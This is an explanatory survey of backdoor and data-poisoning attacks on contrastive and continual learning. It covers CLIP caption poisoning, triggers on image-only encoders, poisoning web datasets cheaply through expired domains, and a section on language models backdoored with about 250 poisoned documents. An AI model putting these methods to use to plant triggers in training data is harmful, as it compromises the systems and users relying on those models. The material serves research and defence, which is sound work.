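# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on contrastive and continual learning

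## What are backdoors, contrastive learning and continual learning?

A backdoor makes a machine-learning model give an answer chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so the backdoor stays hidden. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means slipping in samples they have tampered with. Poisoning can also make a model get one particular input wrong or perform worse overall.

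Contrastive learning and continual learning both train on data that nobody has checked. Contrastive learning trains a network on pairs of related inputs, often collected from the web in quantities too large to inspect by hand. Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of tasks, so new data keeps arriving long after the first round of training. A contrastively trained network often becomes a component of many other systems, and a continually trained one retains some effects of old data. A few bad samples can therefore affect other systems or persist through later training.

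### The encoder and the contrastive loss

An encoder is a network that turns an input into an embedding, a vector of numbers that other systems use in place of the input. A good encoder gives nearby embeddings to inputs with similar content. Researchers usually measure how close two embeddings are by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

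Supervised training relies on human labels to determine which images belong together, but contrastive learning doesn't need labels. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, SimCLR. It makes two altered copies of each image in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two copies of one image form a positive pair, and copies of different images form negative pairs. Because SimCLR doesn't use labels, it treats two different photographs of dogs as a negative pair too. With a batch of 8,192 images, each positive pair is compared with 16,382 negatives.

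The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is usually some version of InfoNCE, a name that comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It scores a guessing game: given one input, pick its true partner out of a line-up that also contains negatives. Write u for the embedding of the input, v⁺ for that of its partner and v₁ to v_K for those of the negatives. Then

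$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s(u,v^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s(u,v^+)/\tau)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s(u,v_i)/\tau)}$$

where s is cosine similarity and τ is a positive number, the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right partner.

Suppose the positive pair has similarity 0.9, two negatives have similarities 0.1 and 0.2, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0.4, whose exponentials are about 6.05, 1.22 and 1.49. The probability is 6.05 divided by their sum, 8.76, or about 0.69, and the loss is its negative natural logarithm, about 0.37. Training can lower the loss by raising the positive pair's similarity or by lowering the negatives' similarities.

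The temperature sets how sharply the loss separates near examples from far ones. At a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same three similarities give a probability above 0.998, and the loss is close to zero. A lower temperature also concentrates the repulsion on the closest negatives. At temperature 0.5, the loss pushes the negative with similarity 0.2 away about 1.2 times as hard as the one with similarity 0.1. At temperature 0.1, it pushes about 2.7 times as hard.

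*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) describes how the contrastive loss arranges embeddings. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so we can treat every embedding as a point on a sphere of radius one. The paper proves that, as the number of negatives grows without limit, the loss splits into two terms. One is smallest when positive pairs coincide (alignment), and the other is smallest when the points spread evenly over the sphere (uniformity). On a finite set of images, no encoder can achieve both perfectly, since all the copies of one image would have to share a single point, so real encoders trade one off against the other.

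The loss does not depend on which shared feature brings a pair together, and that feature can be a trigger. For example, two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, and colour histograms are enough to tell images apart. Chen and colleagues suspected that networks trained with cropping alone exploit this shortcut, matching pairs by colour while learning little about content. They found that adding colour distortion greatly improved the embeddings.

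### Images, captions and what people do with an encoder

CLIP, from OpenAI, applies the same loss to pictures and text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, so that both write into one embedding space. For a batch of N pairs, training computes the similarity of every image to every caption. The N true pairings are the positives and the other N² − N are negatives. With image embeddings x and caption embeddings t, the loss is

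$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(x_i,t_j)/\tau}}-\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(x_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term measures how well the model picks the right caption for each image, and the second measures how well it picks the right image for each caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion mismatched pairings per batch. They started the temperature at 0.07 and adjusted it during training along with the weights. "CLIP-style model" here means any image encoder and text encoder trained this way.

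An encoder cannot classify images on its own, but a CLIP-style model can do it without further training, through zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each candidate class, such as "A photo of a dog". The text encoder embeds each text, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the model predicts the class whose text embedding is nearest to the image embedding. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

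The other common method is a linear probe, in which the user freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on its embeddings of a labelled dataset. SimCLR reached 76.5% on ImageNet this way. The two figures measure different things, because the probe was trained on ImageNet's labels. Some users fine-tune the encoder instead of freezing it. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes this two-stage process, with a large encoder first and a small labelled task afterwards, as the standard pipeline.

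Contrastive learning also complicates the attacker's work. In supervised learning, an attacker who controls the labels can assign the wrong one directly. Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that an attacker targeting an encoder can only try to move an embedding and hope that a classifier someone else builds later misclassifies it.

### Continual learning and forgetting

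Continual learning means training a model incrementally on a stream of data whose distribution changes over time. A standard simple benchmark is Split MNIST, which divides a set of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and presents them in sequence. While the model trains on one task, it gets no examples of the digits from earlier tasks.

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a simple neural network trained on one task and then another rapidly forgets the first, a failure now called catastrophic forgetting. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that the same network can learn both tasks if training mixes them, so the cause is not a lack of capacity. When the tasks come one after the other, training moves the weights to suit the new task, and nothing keeps them near the values that suited the old one.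 Companies often avoid the problem by retraining from scratch on all their data, which is expensive.

The difficulty of continual learning depends on what information the model is given at test time. In task-incremental learning, the model is told which task an input comes from, so it only has to choose between that task's classes, such as the digits zero and one. In domain-incremental learning, the problem stays the same but the setting changes, as when a self-driving car must drive in new weather. In class-incremental learning, the model must choose among all the classes introduced so far, including classes that never appeared together in training.

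One family of remedies, regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss for drifting away from the old model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, puts the penalty on the weights. After task A it estimates how much each weight mattered, and while training on task B it minimises

$$L(w)=L_B(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-a_i)^2$$

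Here L_B is the loss on task B, w_i is the current value of weight i, a_i is its value at the end of task A, F_i is its estimated importance (from the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight), and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the springs on important weights are stiffer. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on a series of tasks, each made by scrambling the pixels of the digit images in a different fixed order. With ordinary training the model forgot the earlier tasks, and with equally stiff springs it had too little freedom to learn the later ones. With EWC it learned the later tasks and still remembered the earlier ones.

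Learning without Forgetting (LwF) puts the penalty on the model's outputs instead. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) first run the new task's images through the old network and record its outputs for the old tasks. They then train on the new labels while penalizing changes to those outputs. The method needs no old data, which helps when that data is private or lost. It works best when the old and new inputs are similar.

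Replay mixes old samples into the new training data. Most versions store a limited number of old samples in a replay memory, though some train a second network to generate substitutes. Van de Ven and colleagues call replay perhaps the most widely used approach. Fairly small amounts of old data can be enough, because keeping a skill takes less training than acquiring it. Regularising the weights, by contrast, often works poorly in class-incremental learning. Some systems combine replay with contrastive training.

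Every remedy for forgetting trades off stability against the ability to learn new tasks, and average accuracy can hide this balance. A model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the scores reversed.

### Kinds of attack, and how to measure them

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started the modern literature on backdoors in neural networks with *BadNets*. They built a classifier of US road signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point. The attacker wants the trigger to work and the model to otherwise pass its owner's tests.

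Targeted poisoning also changes the training data but uses no trigger. It causes the model to produce the wrong output for one particular input, such as a certain photograph, without affecting the rest. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to damage the model's overall performance. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as an "availability" attack and notes that routine performance checks usually reveal it. Some authors use "data poisoning" only for indiscriminate attacks and treat backdoors separately, while NIST counts all of these as poisoning.

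Any of these attacks may be clean-label, meaning the tampered samples keep their correct labels or captions. NIST considers this assumption more realistic for backdoors, but notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

Researchers often use two measures to evaluate backdoors. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes one experiment with a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The poisoning rate, the share of training samples that the attacker had tampered with, was 1%. The attack success rate was 98.3% and clean accuracy was 82.1%.

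Clean accuracy and attack success rate both need a baseline. To judge the harm done to a model with a clean accuracy of 82.1%, one has to know how accurate the same model is when trained without poison. An unpoisoned model will also assign some triggered inputs to the target class by mistake, so the baseline for attack success is rarely exactly zero. Targeted poisoning involves only one input, so researchers have to measure its success differently. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and reported the fraction that misclassified the chosen image.

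### What the attacker can reach

The weakest assumption about the attacker is that they can add some samples to the training data. Carlini and Terzis stress that web data is used for training without human review, so an attacker can poison it without breaking into any system. Carlini and Terzis also found that poisoning 0.01% of the training data can be enough to create a backdoor. The attacker does not need to know much about the model either. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the network nor the training method and has only a few examples of the target class. To use the backdoor, however, the attacker must also be able to put the trigger into the trained model's inputs.

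An attacker who controls the training code or the released weights is in a much stronger position. Gu and colleagues considered customers who outsource training, or who download a trained network and adapt it. These customers may check accuracy on held-out data, but a competent backdoor leaves that accuracy intact. Adapting the network may not remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign classifier on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Tampering with the training code can have a similar effect, even if the attacker never sees the data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) studies an attacker who alters only the part of a public codebase that computes the loss. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) adds federated training, in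 which many participants send updates to a shared model and a few may be malicious.

Continual learning gives attackers positions that don't exist in a single training run. An attacker may control one task in a sequence while everyone else trains honestly, which is the other case that Guo and colleagues examine. This attacker's backdoor is hard to preserve because each later task changes the weights that hold it.

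An attacker with access to the replay memory can affect training beyond a single task. A poisoned sample in a task's own data is no longer used once that task ends, but one in the replay memory can be reused in every later task until it is removed.

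## How can a few captioned images backdoor a CLIP-style model?

An attacker can backdoor a CLIP-style model by adding a trigger to a few hundred training images and giving each one a caption that names the attacker's target. Training moves each image's embedding closer to its caption's embedding. Because the tampered images share the trigger, the image encoder learns to place any image with the trigger near texts about the target.

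Carlini and Terzis were the first to test this on models trained on images and captions. They adapted methods that already worked on supervised classifiers, and their contribution was measuring how little poisoned data the attack needs. Earlier clean-label attacks on supervised classifiers needed a poisoning rate of about 1%. That would be four million images in CLIP's training set of 400 million pairs, far more than an attacker could realistically plant. Carlini and Terzis assumed an attacker who could tamper with 100 to 10,000 times fewer images.

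### Why the captions have to vary

Targeted poisoning is simpler than a backdoor. To make a model classify one particular photograph of a cat as a basketball, an attacker adds copies of that photograph to the training data, each with a different caption about basketball. Carlini and Terzis found captions by searching the training set for the target word. Some fitted badly, such as one about a basketball hoop on the side of a rural home, but enough fitted for the attack to work. For a backdoor, the attacker uses many different photographs and puts the trigger on all of them.

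Unlike a wrong label, a wrong caption can be fitted in more than one way. To fit a poisoned pair of image x and caption c, training has to raise the similarity s(f(x), g(c)), where f is the image encoder and g is the text encoder. It can change f, which moves the image's embedding towards the caption's, change g, which moves the caption's embedding towards the image's, or change both a little. All of these lower the loss, but an attacker who wants to control image classification gains only if f changes.

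Varied captions make it easier for training to fit the poisoned pairs by changing the image encoder f than by changing the text encoder. To fit fifty pairs through the text encoder, training would have to move the embeddings of fifty basketball captions towards that of one cat photograph, and such captions would then match genuine pictures of basketball less well. Training can instead fit all fifty pairs by changing f to move the photograph's embedding towards those of the captions.

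A simplified calculation shows that variety also helps the attack carry over to texts the attacker never used, such as the ones a user writes for zero-shot classification. Ignore the negatives and hold the text encoder fixed. The image embedding that best fits K captions then points in the direction of their average. If any two captions about the target have cosine similarity c, the similarity between the fitted image and a new caption about the target is

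$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\left(1+(K-1)\,c\right)/K}}$$

With c = 0.4, this is 0.40 for one caption and 0.52 for three, and it approaches 0.63 as K grows. The value rises because averaging cancels what is specific to each caption and keeps what they share.

To test which encoder absorbs the poison, Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on data that paired sheep captions with pictures of aeroplanes. They then searched with new sheep captions and counted how often an aeroplane appeared among the ten best matches. This happened for 94% of the captions when both encoders could change, 92% when only the image encoder could, 91% when only the text encoder could, and 3% when both were frozen. Either encoder can therefore absorb the poison, although when both could change, the image embeddings moved further than the text embeddings.

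Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, tested the backdoor of Carlini and Terzis more directly by reproducing it in a fine-tuned CLIP model, then swapping encoders between that model and a clean one. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.99% with the poisoned image encoder and clean text encoder, but only 9.94%, about chance, with the clean image encoder and poisoned text encoder. In this case practically all of the backdoor was in the image encoder, as expected from the argument about varied captions.

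### How much poison the attacks needed

Carlini and Terzis used two collections of captioned web images, Conceptual Captions (3 million pairs) and a subset of YFCC (15 million pairs). For targeted poisoning, they chose random images, assigned each a random ImageNet class as its target, and added 1 to 512 poisoned pairs per image.

Poisoning three of the 3 million pairs (0.0001%) gave a 40% success rate across 32 models classifying images into 1,000 classes. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled images, had needed a poisoning rate a thousand times higher. On YFCC, poisoning 15 of 15 million pairs succeeded 20% of the time, half as often as on the smaller dataset, though the poisoning rate was the same and the attacker had five times as many poisoned pairs. Carlini and Terzis nevertheless conclude that the larger dataset was not much harder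 to poison.

A backdoor has to work on any image that carries the trigger, and it took more poisoned images than targeted poisoning did. With 300 poisoned images in Conceptual Captions, a rate of 0.01%, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. The trigger was a checkerboard patch covering about half a percent of the image. Carlini and Terzis could test several targeted poisonings in one model, but they planted only one backdoor per model, so each poisoning rate required 32 models. Training the models for all three rates took roughly 10,000 GPU hours. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower clean accuracy.

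Whether a backdoor worked also depended on how the encoder was used. In targeted poisoning, the linear probe misclassified the chosen image if and only if the zero-shot classifier did. Backdoors, however, could fool the zero-shot classifier and leave the linear probe unaffected, and Carlini and Terzis did not know why. Zero-shot classification compares images with texts, which is the comparison the poison alters, while a linear probe learns its class boundaries from clean images. This difference does not explain the gap by itself, because it is also present in targeted poisoning, where there was no gap.

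Xiang and colleagues did not see this gap in their reproduction. The trigger worked nearly 100% of the time on classifiers trained on the frozen image embeddings. Their model started from OpenAI's weights and sorted images into ten classes instead of a thousand, so the original gap remains unexplained. But when they used the same model to match images with text queries, the attack's success measure dropped to 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A high attack success rate in classification is therefore weak evidence about the risk to a search engine built on the same model.

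### The backdoor z-score

Training 32 models for every condition would have taken too much compute for a systematic study, so Carlini and Terzis devised a less noisy measure, the backdoor z-score. It is based on how similar the embeddings of two images become when both images carry the trigger. In one of their backdoored models, the embeddings of two random clean images typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, which rose to 0.78 when both images carried the trigger. The chance that a model gives two images the same class rises exponentially with this similarity, so the z-score is a reasonable stand-in for attack success.

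The z-score expresses this rise in units of the normal spread:

$$z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\,s\big(f(u\oplus b),f(v\oplus b)\big)-\operatorname{mean}\,s\big(f(u),f(v)\big)}{\sigma}$$

Here u and v are random images, u ⊕ b is u with the trigger b added, and σ is the standard deviation of the similarity between clean images. The formula printed in the paper divides by the variance, σ², but the text describes the rise from 0.1 to 0.78 as five standard deviations. If a rise of 0.68 is five standard deviations, then σ is about 0.14, and dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37. The paper's reported scores for its 30-million-parameter models are between 5.1 and 5.9, which supports the description in the text.

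With this measure, eight models per condition were enough. However, the score only indicates whether triggered images cluster together, not whether they cluster near the attacker's target.

### Does more data dilute the poison?

Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned images at 300 and varied the training set from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. The strength of the backdoor hardly changed, even though the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With only 75 poisoned images, the backdoor stayed strong up to a million pairs and weakened at two and three million. They suggest that once the training set contains enough poisoned samples, it can grow without weakening the attack. The results with 75 images show that this threshold rises somewhat with the size of the dataset.

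Yang and colleagues instead kept the poisoning rate fixed and trained on a quarter, a half and all of one dataset. They found no correlation between dataset size and the attack's success, although the full dataset had four times as many poisoned samples as the smallest. This would be expected if even the smallest set was past the threshold.

The largest test of this idea was on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Language models are trained to predict text, without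 a contrastive loss, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to CLIP-style models. But the pattern is similar, so judging a large training run by its poisoning rate alone can make it look safer than it is.

In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, larger encoders were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters. At 5 million, the z-score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others. At 30 million, the largest size tested, the attack worked every time.

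Larger triggers worked better, up to a point. With 75 poisoned images, each 224 pixels wide, a 2 by 2 pixel patch had no effect and a 4 by 4 patch began to work. A 16 by 16 patch worked significantly better, and a 32 by 32 patch did no better than that.

### Replications

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* to test detectors that look for local outliers. They used the same dataset, type of image encoder (a ResNet-50) and poisoning rate (0.01%). Their attack success rate was 100%, twice the original figure.

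The difference between the two figures may come from the captions. Huang and colleagues wrote theirs from a template similar to the text used in the zero-shot test, whereas Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the training set and assumed the attacker did not know the test. Huang and colleagues also used only one target, "banana". A review by Kuniyilh and Machacy attributes a success rate above 90% to the original attack, but that number fits the replication's figure better than the original's.

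The replication also complicates the finding about model size, because the encoder's design evidently matters too. Huang and colleagues searched roughly for the lowest poisoning rate that worked with each trigger. For a ViT-B/16, a larger image encoder of a different design, they used a rate ten times as high, 0.1%, and the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. A clean-label version, in which the trigger appeared only on images whose captions already named the target, succeeded 95% of the time on the ResNet-50 and 19% on the ViT-B/16.

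*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) supplies two further measurements from work on a defence. The table sets them beside the others.

| Experiment | Training pairs | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, ResNet-50 | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | about 50% |
| Huang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 2.3 million | about 230 | 0.01% | 100% |
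| Huang and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 2.3 million | about 2,300 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* | 1 million | 150 | 0.015% | 78% |
| *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* | about 3 million | 1,500 | about 0.05% | 99.94% |

The models in the last four rows are weak, with zero-shot ImageNet accuracy ranging from about 10% to 19%. The best of OpenAI's original CLIP models, which had over a hundred times as much training data, reached 76.2%.

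A model can apparently also acquire a backdoor from web data without an attacker. Huang and colleagues noticed that Conceptual Captions contains 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption, about 0.03% of the dataset. They searched for a pattern that would make a model classify any image as that cake, and found one that worked on 92% of ImageNet test images in their own model. Another worked on 99% in a public model trained on a related, larger dataset. This is good evidence of an accidental backdoor but not proof, because such a search can sometimes find a pattern that fools a clean model too.

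### Getting poisoned images into a web dataset

These experiments assume that the attacker can place samples in the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this can be cheap. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storing and sharing the images would be costly and could infringe copyright. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images again, and by then some of the domains have expired. An attacker who buys an expired domain can choose which images its old addresses return.

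In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. An attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the dataset for $60 a year at 2023 prices, and Carlini and Terzis planted their backdoor at that poisoning rate. New datasets have the same weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. To check whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

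The buyer of a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the published list. To test whether an attack could still work, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the data, and trained a model on it. They replaced images whose existing captions suited the target, and targeted poisoning succeeded 60% of the time. In a variant that aimed to make a harmless image trigger the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, over 90% of attempts succeeded. The experiment is much closer to real training than those on 3 million pairs, but it involved a single model and did not test a backdoor.

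Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used this method. In Conceptual Captions, they found one domain whose owner and images had both changed, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

One defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem. But websites often resize or recompress their pictures for innocent reasons, and the hashes then no longer match. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Hashes also don't protect against an image that was already poisoned when the curators listed it.

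### Newer and larger models

Several recent studies start from a pretrained CLIP model and poison the data for a further round of training, which takes far less compute than pretraining. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes backdoors planted this way in two CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. *BadCLIP++* (2026) also starts from one of OpenAI's models and aims to plant backdoors that survive later fine-tuning on clean data. These studies show that a well-trained model can still acquire a backdoor, but they don't measure how many poisoned images a full pretraining run on hundreds of millions of pairs would require.

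Other studies focus on the captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports a success rate above 87% for targeted poisoning through captions during pretraining. Xiang and colleagues tested whether the same method could produce a text encoder that responds to a trigger in a user's search query. Even the strongest version they tried failed to move the attacker's target up the search results. But when they altered the text encoder's weights directly, triggered queries matched images of the target class 99.1% of the time. That attack requires control of the released model, which is much more access than an attacker needs to add captions to a dataset.

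Vision-language models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures, seem harder to poison. They feed image embeddings into a language model, and attackers usually target the fine-tuning stage. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) compares three triggers on LLaVA-7B. At a poisoning rate of 10%, their success rates ranged from 37% to 99%, and at 0.1% all three failed completely. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that image triggers that did poorly on LLaVA-1.5 at a 1% poisoning rate worked reliably at about 5%.

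These rates are hundreds of times higher than those that sufficed for CLIP-style models, but the comparison may be misleading. Fine-tuning sets are usually much smaller than pretraining sets, so the same poisoning rate means fewer poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples mattered more than the rate when fine-tuning language models, too. The attacks at 0.1% may have failed only because LLaVA was trained on too few poisoned samples.

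## How is a trigger learned without labels or captions?

An attacker who poisons captions can put the target's name beside an unrelated picture, but image-only contrastive learning has no text or labels to falsify. Training makes two altered copies of each picture and pulls their embeddings together, so the attacker has to link a trigger to a class by supplying pictures that combine the two.

Adding the trigger to random pictures does not create this link. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Saha, Tejankar and colleagues pasted a coloured patch on 5% of the training pictures, regardless of class, in ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 random classes. On patched test pictures, a classifier built on the resulting encoder was only about five percentage points less accurate than one built on a clean encoder. Saha and colleagues believe the encoder did not associate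 the patch strongly with any class because it appeared with all of them.

Most experiments in this area use SimCLR or one of three related methods. MoCo uses a queue of recent embeddings as negatives. BYOL and SimSiam have no explicit negatives and only match the two copies of each picture, but researchers usually count them as contrastive learning too. After training the encoder, researchers train a classifier on clean, labelled pictures and test whether the trigger fools it.

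### Showing the trigger with only one class

SSL-Backdoor, the main attack that Saha and colleagues studied, puts the patch only on pictures of the target class. The attacker posts these pictures on the web and waits for someone to collect them, without knowing anything about the encoder or how its owner will train it. In the experiments, Saha and colleagues patched half the pictures of one class, about 650 pictures or 0.5% of the training set.

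One suggested explanation is that the patch is an unusually easy feature to learn. It looks almost the same in both altered copies of a picture, so the encoder can match the copies partly by detecting it. Since the patch appears only in pictures of the target class, the encoder also learns to associate it with that class. At test time, adding the patch to a picture of something else is enough to move that picture's representation towards the target class.

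The attack worked, but not reliably. Saha and colleagues added the patch to 4,950 test pictures from other classes and counted how many the classifier assigned to the target. Averaged over ten pairs of target class and patch, the count was 461 (about 9%) with MoCo v2 and 1,442 (about 29%) with BYOL, compared with 23 and 15, respectively, with clean encoders. The count varied widely with the target and patch. With BYOL, it ranged from 289 for "vacuum cleaner" to 3,682 for "gas mask".

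If matching two copies causes the problem, methods that don't match copies should be safer. Saha and colleagues tested two older methods, which train the encoder either to reassemble shuffled pieces of a picture or to recognise how far a picture has been rotated. The attack barely affected either. However, classifiers built on these encoders were only about 20% accurate, so the encoders may have learned too little to pick up the trigger. The masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, is a better comparison. It reached 64% clean accuracy, and the attack raised its average count only from 13 to 82. But Saha and colleagues fine-tuned this whole encoder on clean pictures instead of freezing it, which may also have weakened the backdoor.

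They also tested another explanation, that random cropping might leave the patch in one copy and the rest of the picture in the other, so that training pulls the embedding of the patch towards that of, say, a dog. When they put the patch in only one of the two copies, the average count with MoCo v2 dropped from 461 to 52, so the attack seems to need the patch in both. This rules out the cropping explanation but doesn't prove that the model associates the patch with the class, which *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) still describes as a hypothesis.

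### Making the trigger survive augmentation

Augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring that produces the two copies, can destroy a trigger before the encoder learns it. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* by varying the position of the trigger patch. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, a randomly placed patch succeeded 33% to 53% of the time, depending on the training method. A patch always placed in the same corner, which cropping often removes, succeeded about 11% of the time, roughly chance with ten classes.

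The CTRL attack replaces SSL-Backdoor's patch with a faint repeating pattern spread over the whole picture. People don't notice the pattern, and almost any crop contains some of it. As in SSL-Backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to target-class pictures and has no control over training.

A simplified model explains why a trigger that survives in both copies becomes tied to the class. Suppose that the embedding of a picture x with trigger r is a mixture of the two:

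$$f(x\oplus r)=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,f(r)$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share. Write x⁺ and r⁺ for the picture and trigger as they appear in the other copy. Training tries to raise the similarity of the two copies, which is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+\alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+)+f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

The first term grows when the encoder detects the picture's content in both copies, and the second grows when it detects the trigger in both. The last term grows when the trigger's embedding moves closer to that of the target-class content, which creates the backdoor. Real encoders mix features this way only approximately.

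The last term also implies that a stronger trigger does not always work better. Its weight, α(1 − α), is largest when α is one half and vanishes when the trigger is either imperceptible to the encoder or so strong that it overwhelms the picture. Li and colleagues tested this by strengthening the trigger both in the poisoned pictures and at test time. The attack success rate rose to 100% and then fell to zero. In a supervised attack, where a label ties the trigger to the class, the rate rose to about 100% and stayed there.

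With its default trigger and a poisoning rate of 1%, CTRL succeeded 62% to 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 39% of the time on ImageNet-100. The paper's headline figure of at least 99% comes from CIFAR-10, with a much stronger trigger at test time than in the poisoned pictures. This is a fair test because the attacker chooses what to show the trained model, but a stronger trigger is also easier to notice. The encoder also affected the success rate on CIFAR-10, which was 85% with a ResNet-18 and 38% with a ShuffleNet-V2, although Li and colleagues describe the attack as insensitive to the encoder. Fine-tuning the whole model on clean data, instead of training only the classifier, reduced the success rate from 86% to 72%.

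CTRL also depends on which alterations the victim uses. Li and colleagues left out blurring, which is part of SimCLR's usual recipe for ImageNet. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues added blurring on ImageNet-100 (*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, 2024), CTRL's success rate dropped from 36% to 1%. The pattern survives cropping because it covers the whole picture, but blurring removes fine detail everywhere.

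### Using random crops to pair two things

Other attacks exploit random cropping instead of withstanding it. They put two things in one picture, so that two crops of it sometimes each show a different one. Training then pulls the embeddings of the two things together.

Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) first used this idea in *PoisonedEncoder* for targeted poisoning, without a trigger. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake one photograph of a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. The attacker joins that photograph to various photographs of speed-limit signs and adds the combined pictures to the training data. The attacker needs photographs of the target class (50 in most experiments) but does not need to know the rest of the training data, the encoder or the loss.

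Liu and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, then built classifiers for other datasets. The attack succeeded in eight of ten trials on STL10 (everyday pictures in ten classes), nine of ten on a face-mask detection task, and five of ten on satellite photographs. On STL10, the average cosine similarity between the chosen photograph and photographs of the target class was 0.69, compared with 0.18 without the attack.

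The classifier also has to recognise the target class, or moving a photograph close to that class achieves little. On STL10, the attack succeeded 100% of the time for most target classes but only 11% of the time for "dog", a class where the classifier recognised only about half of the clean pictures.

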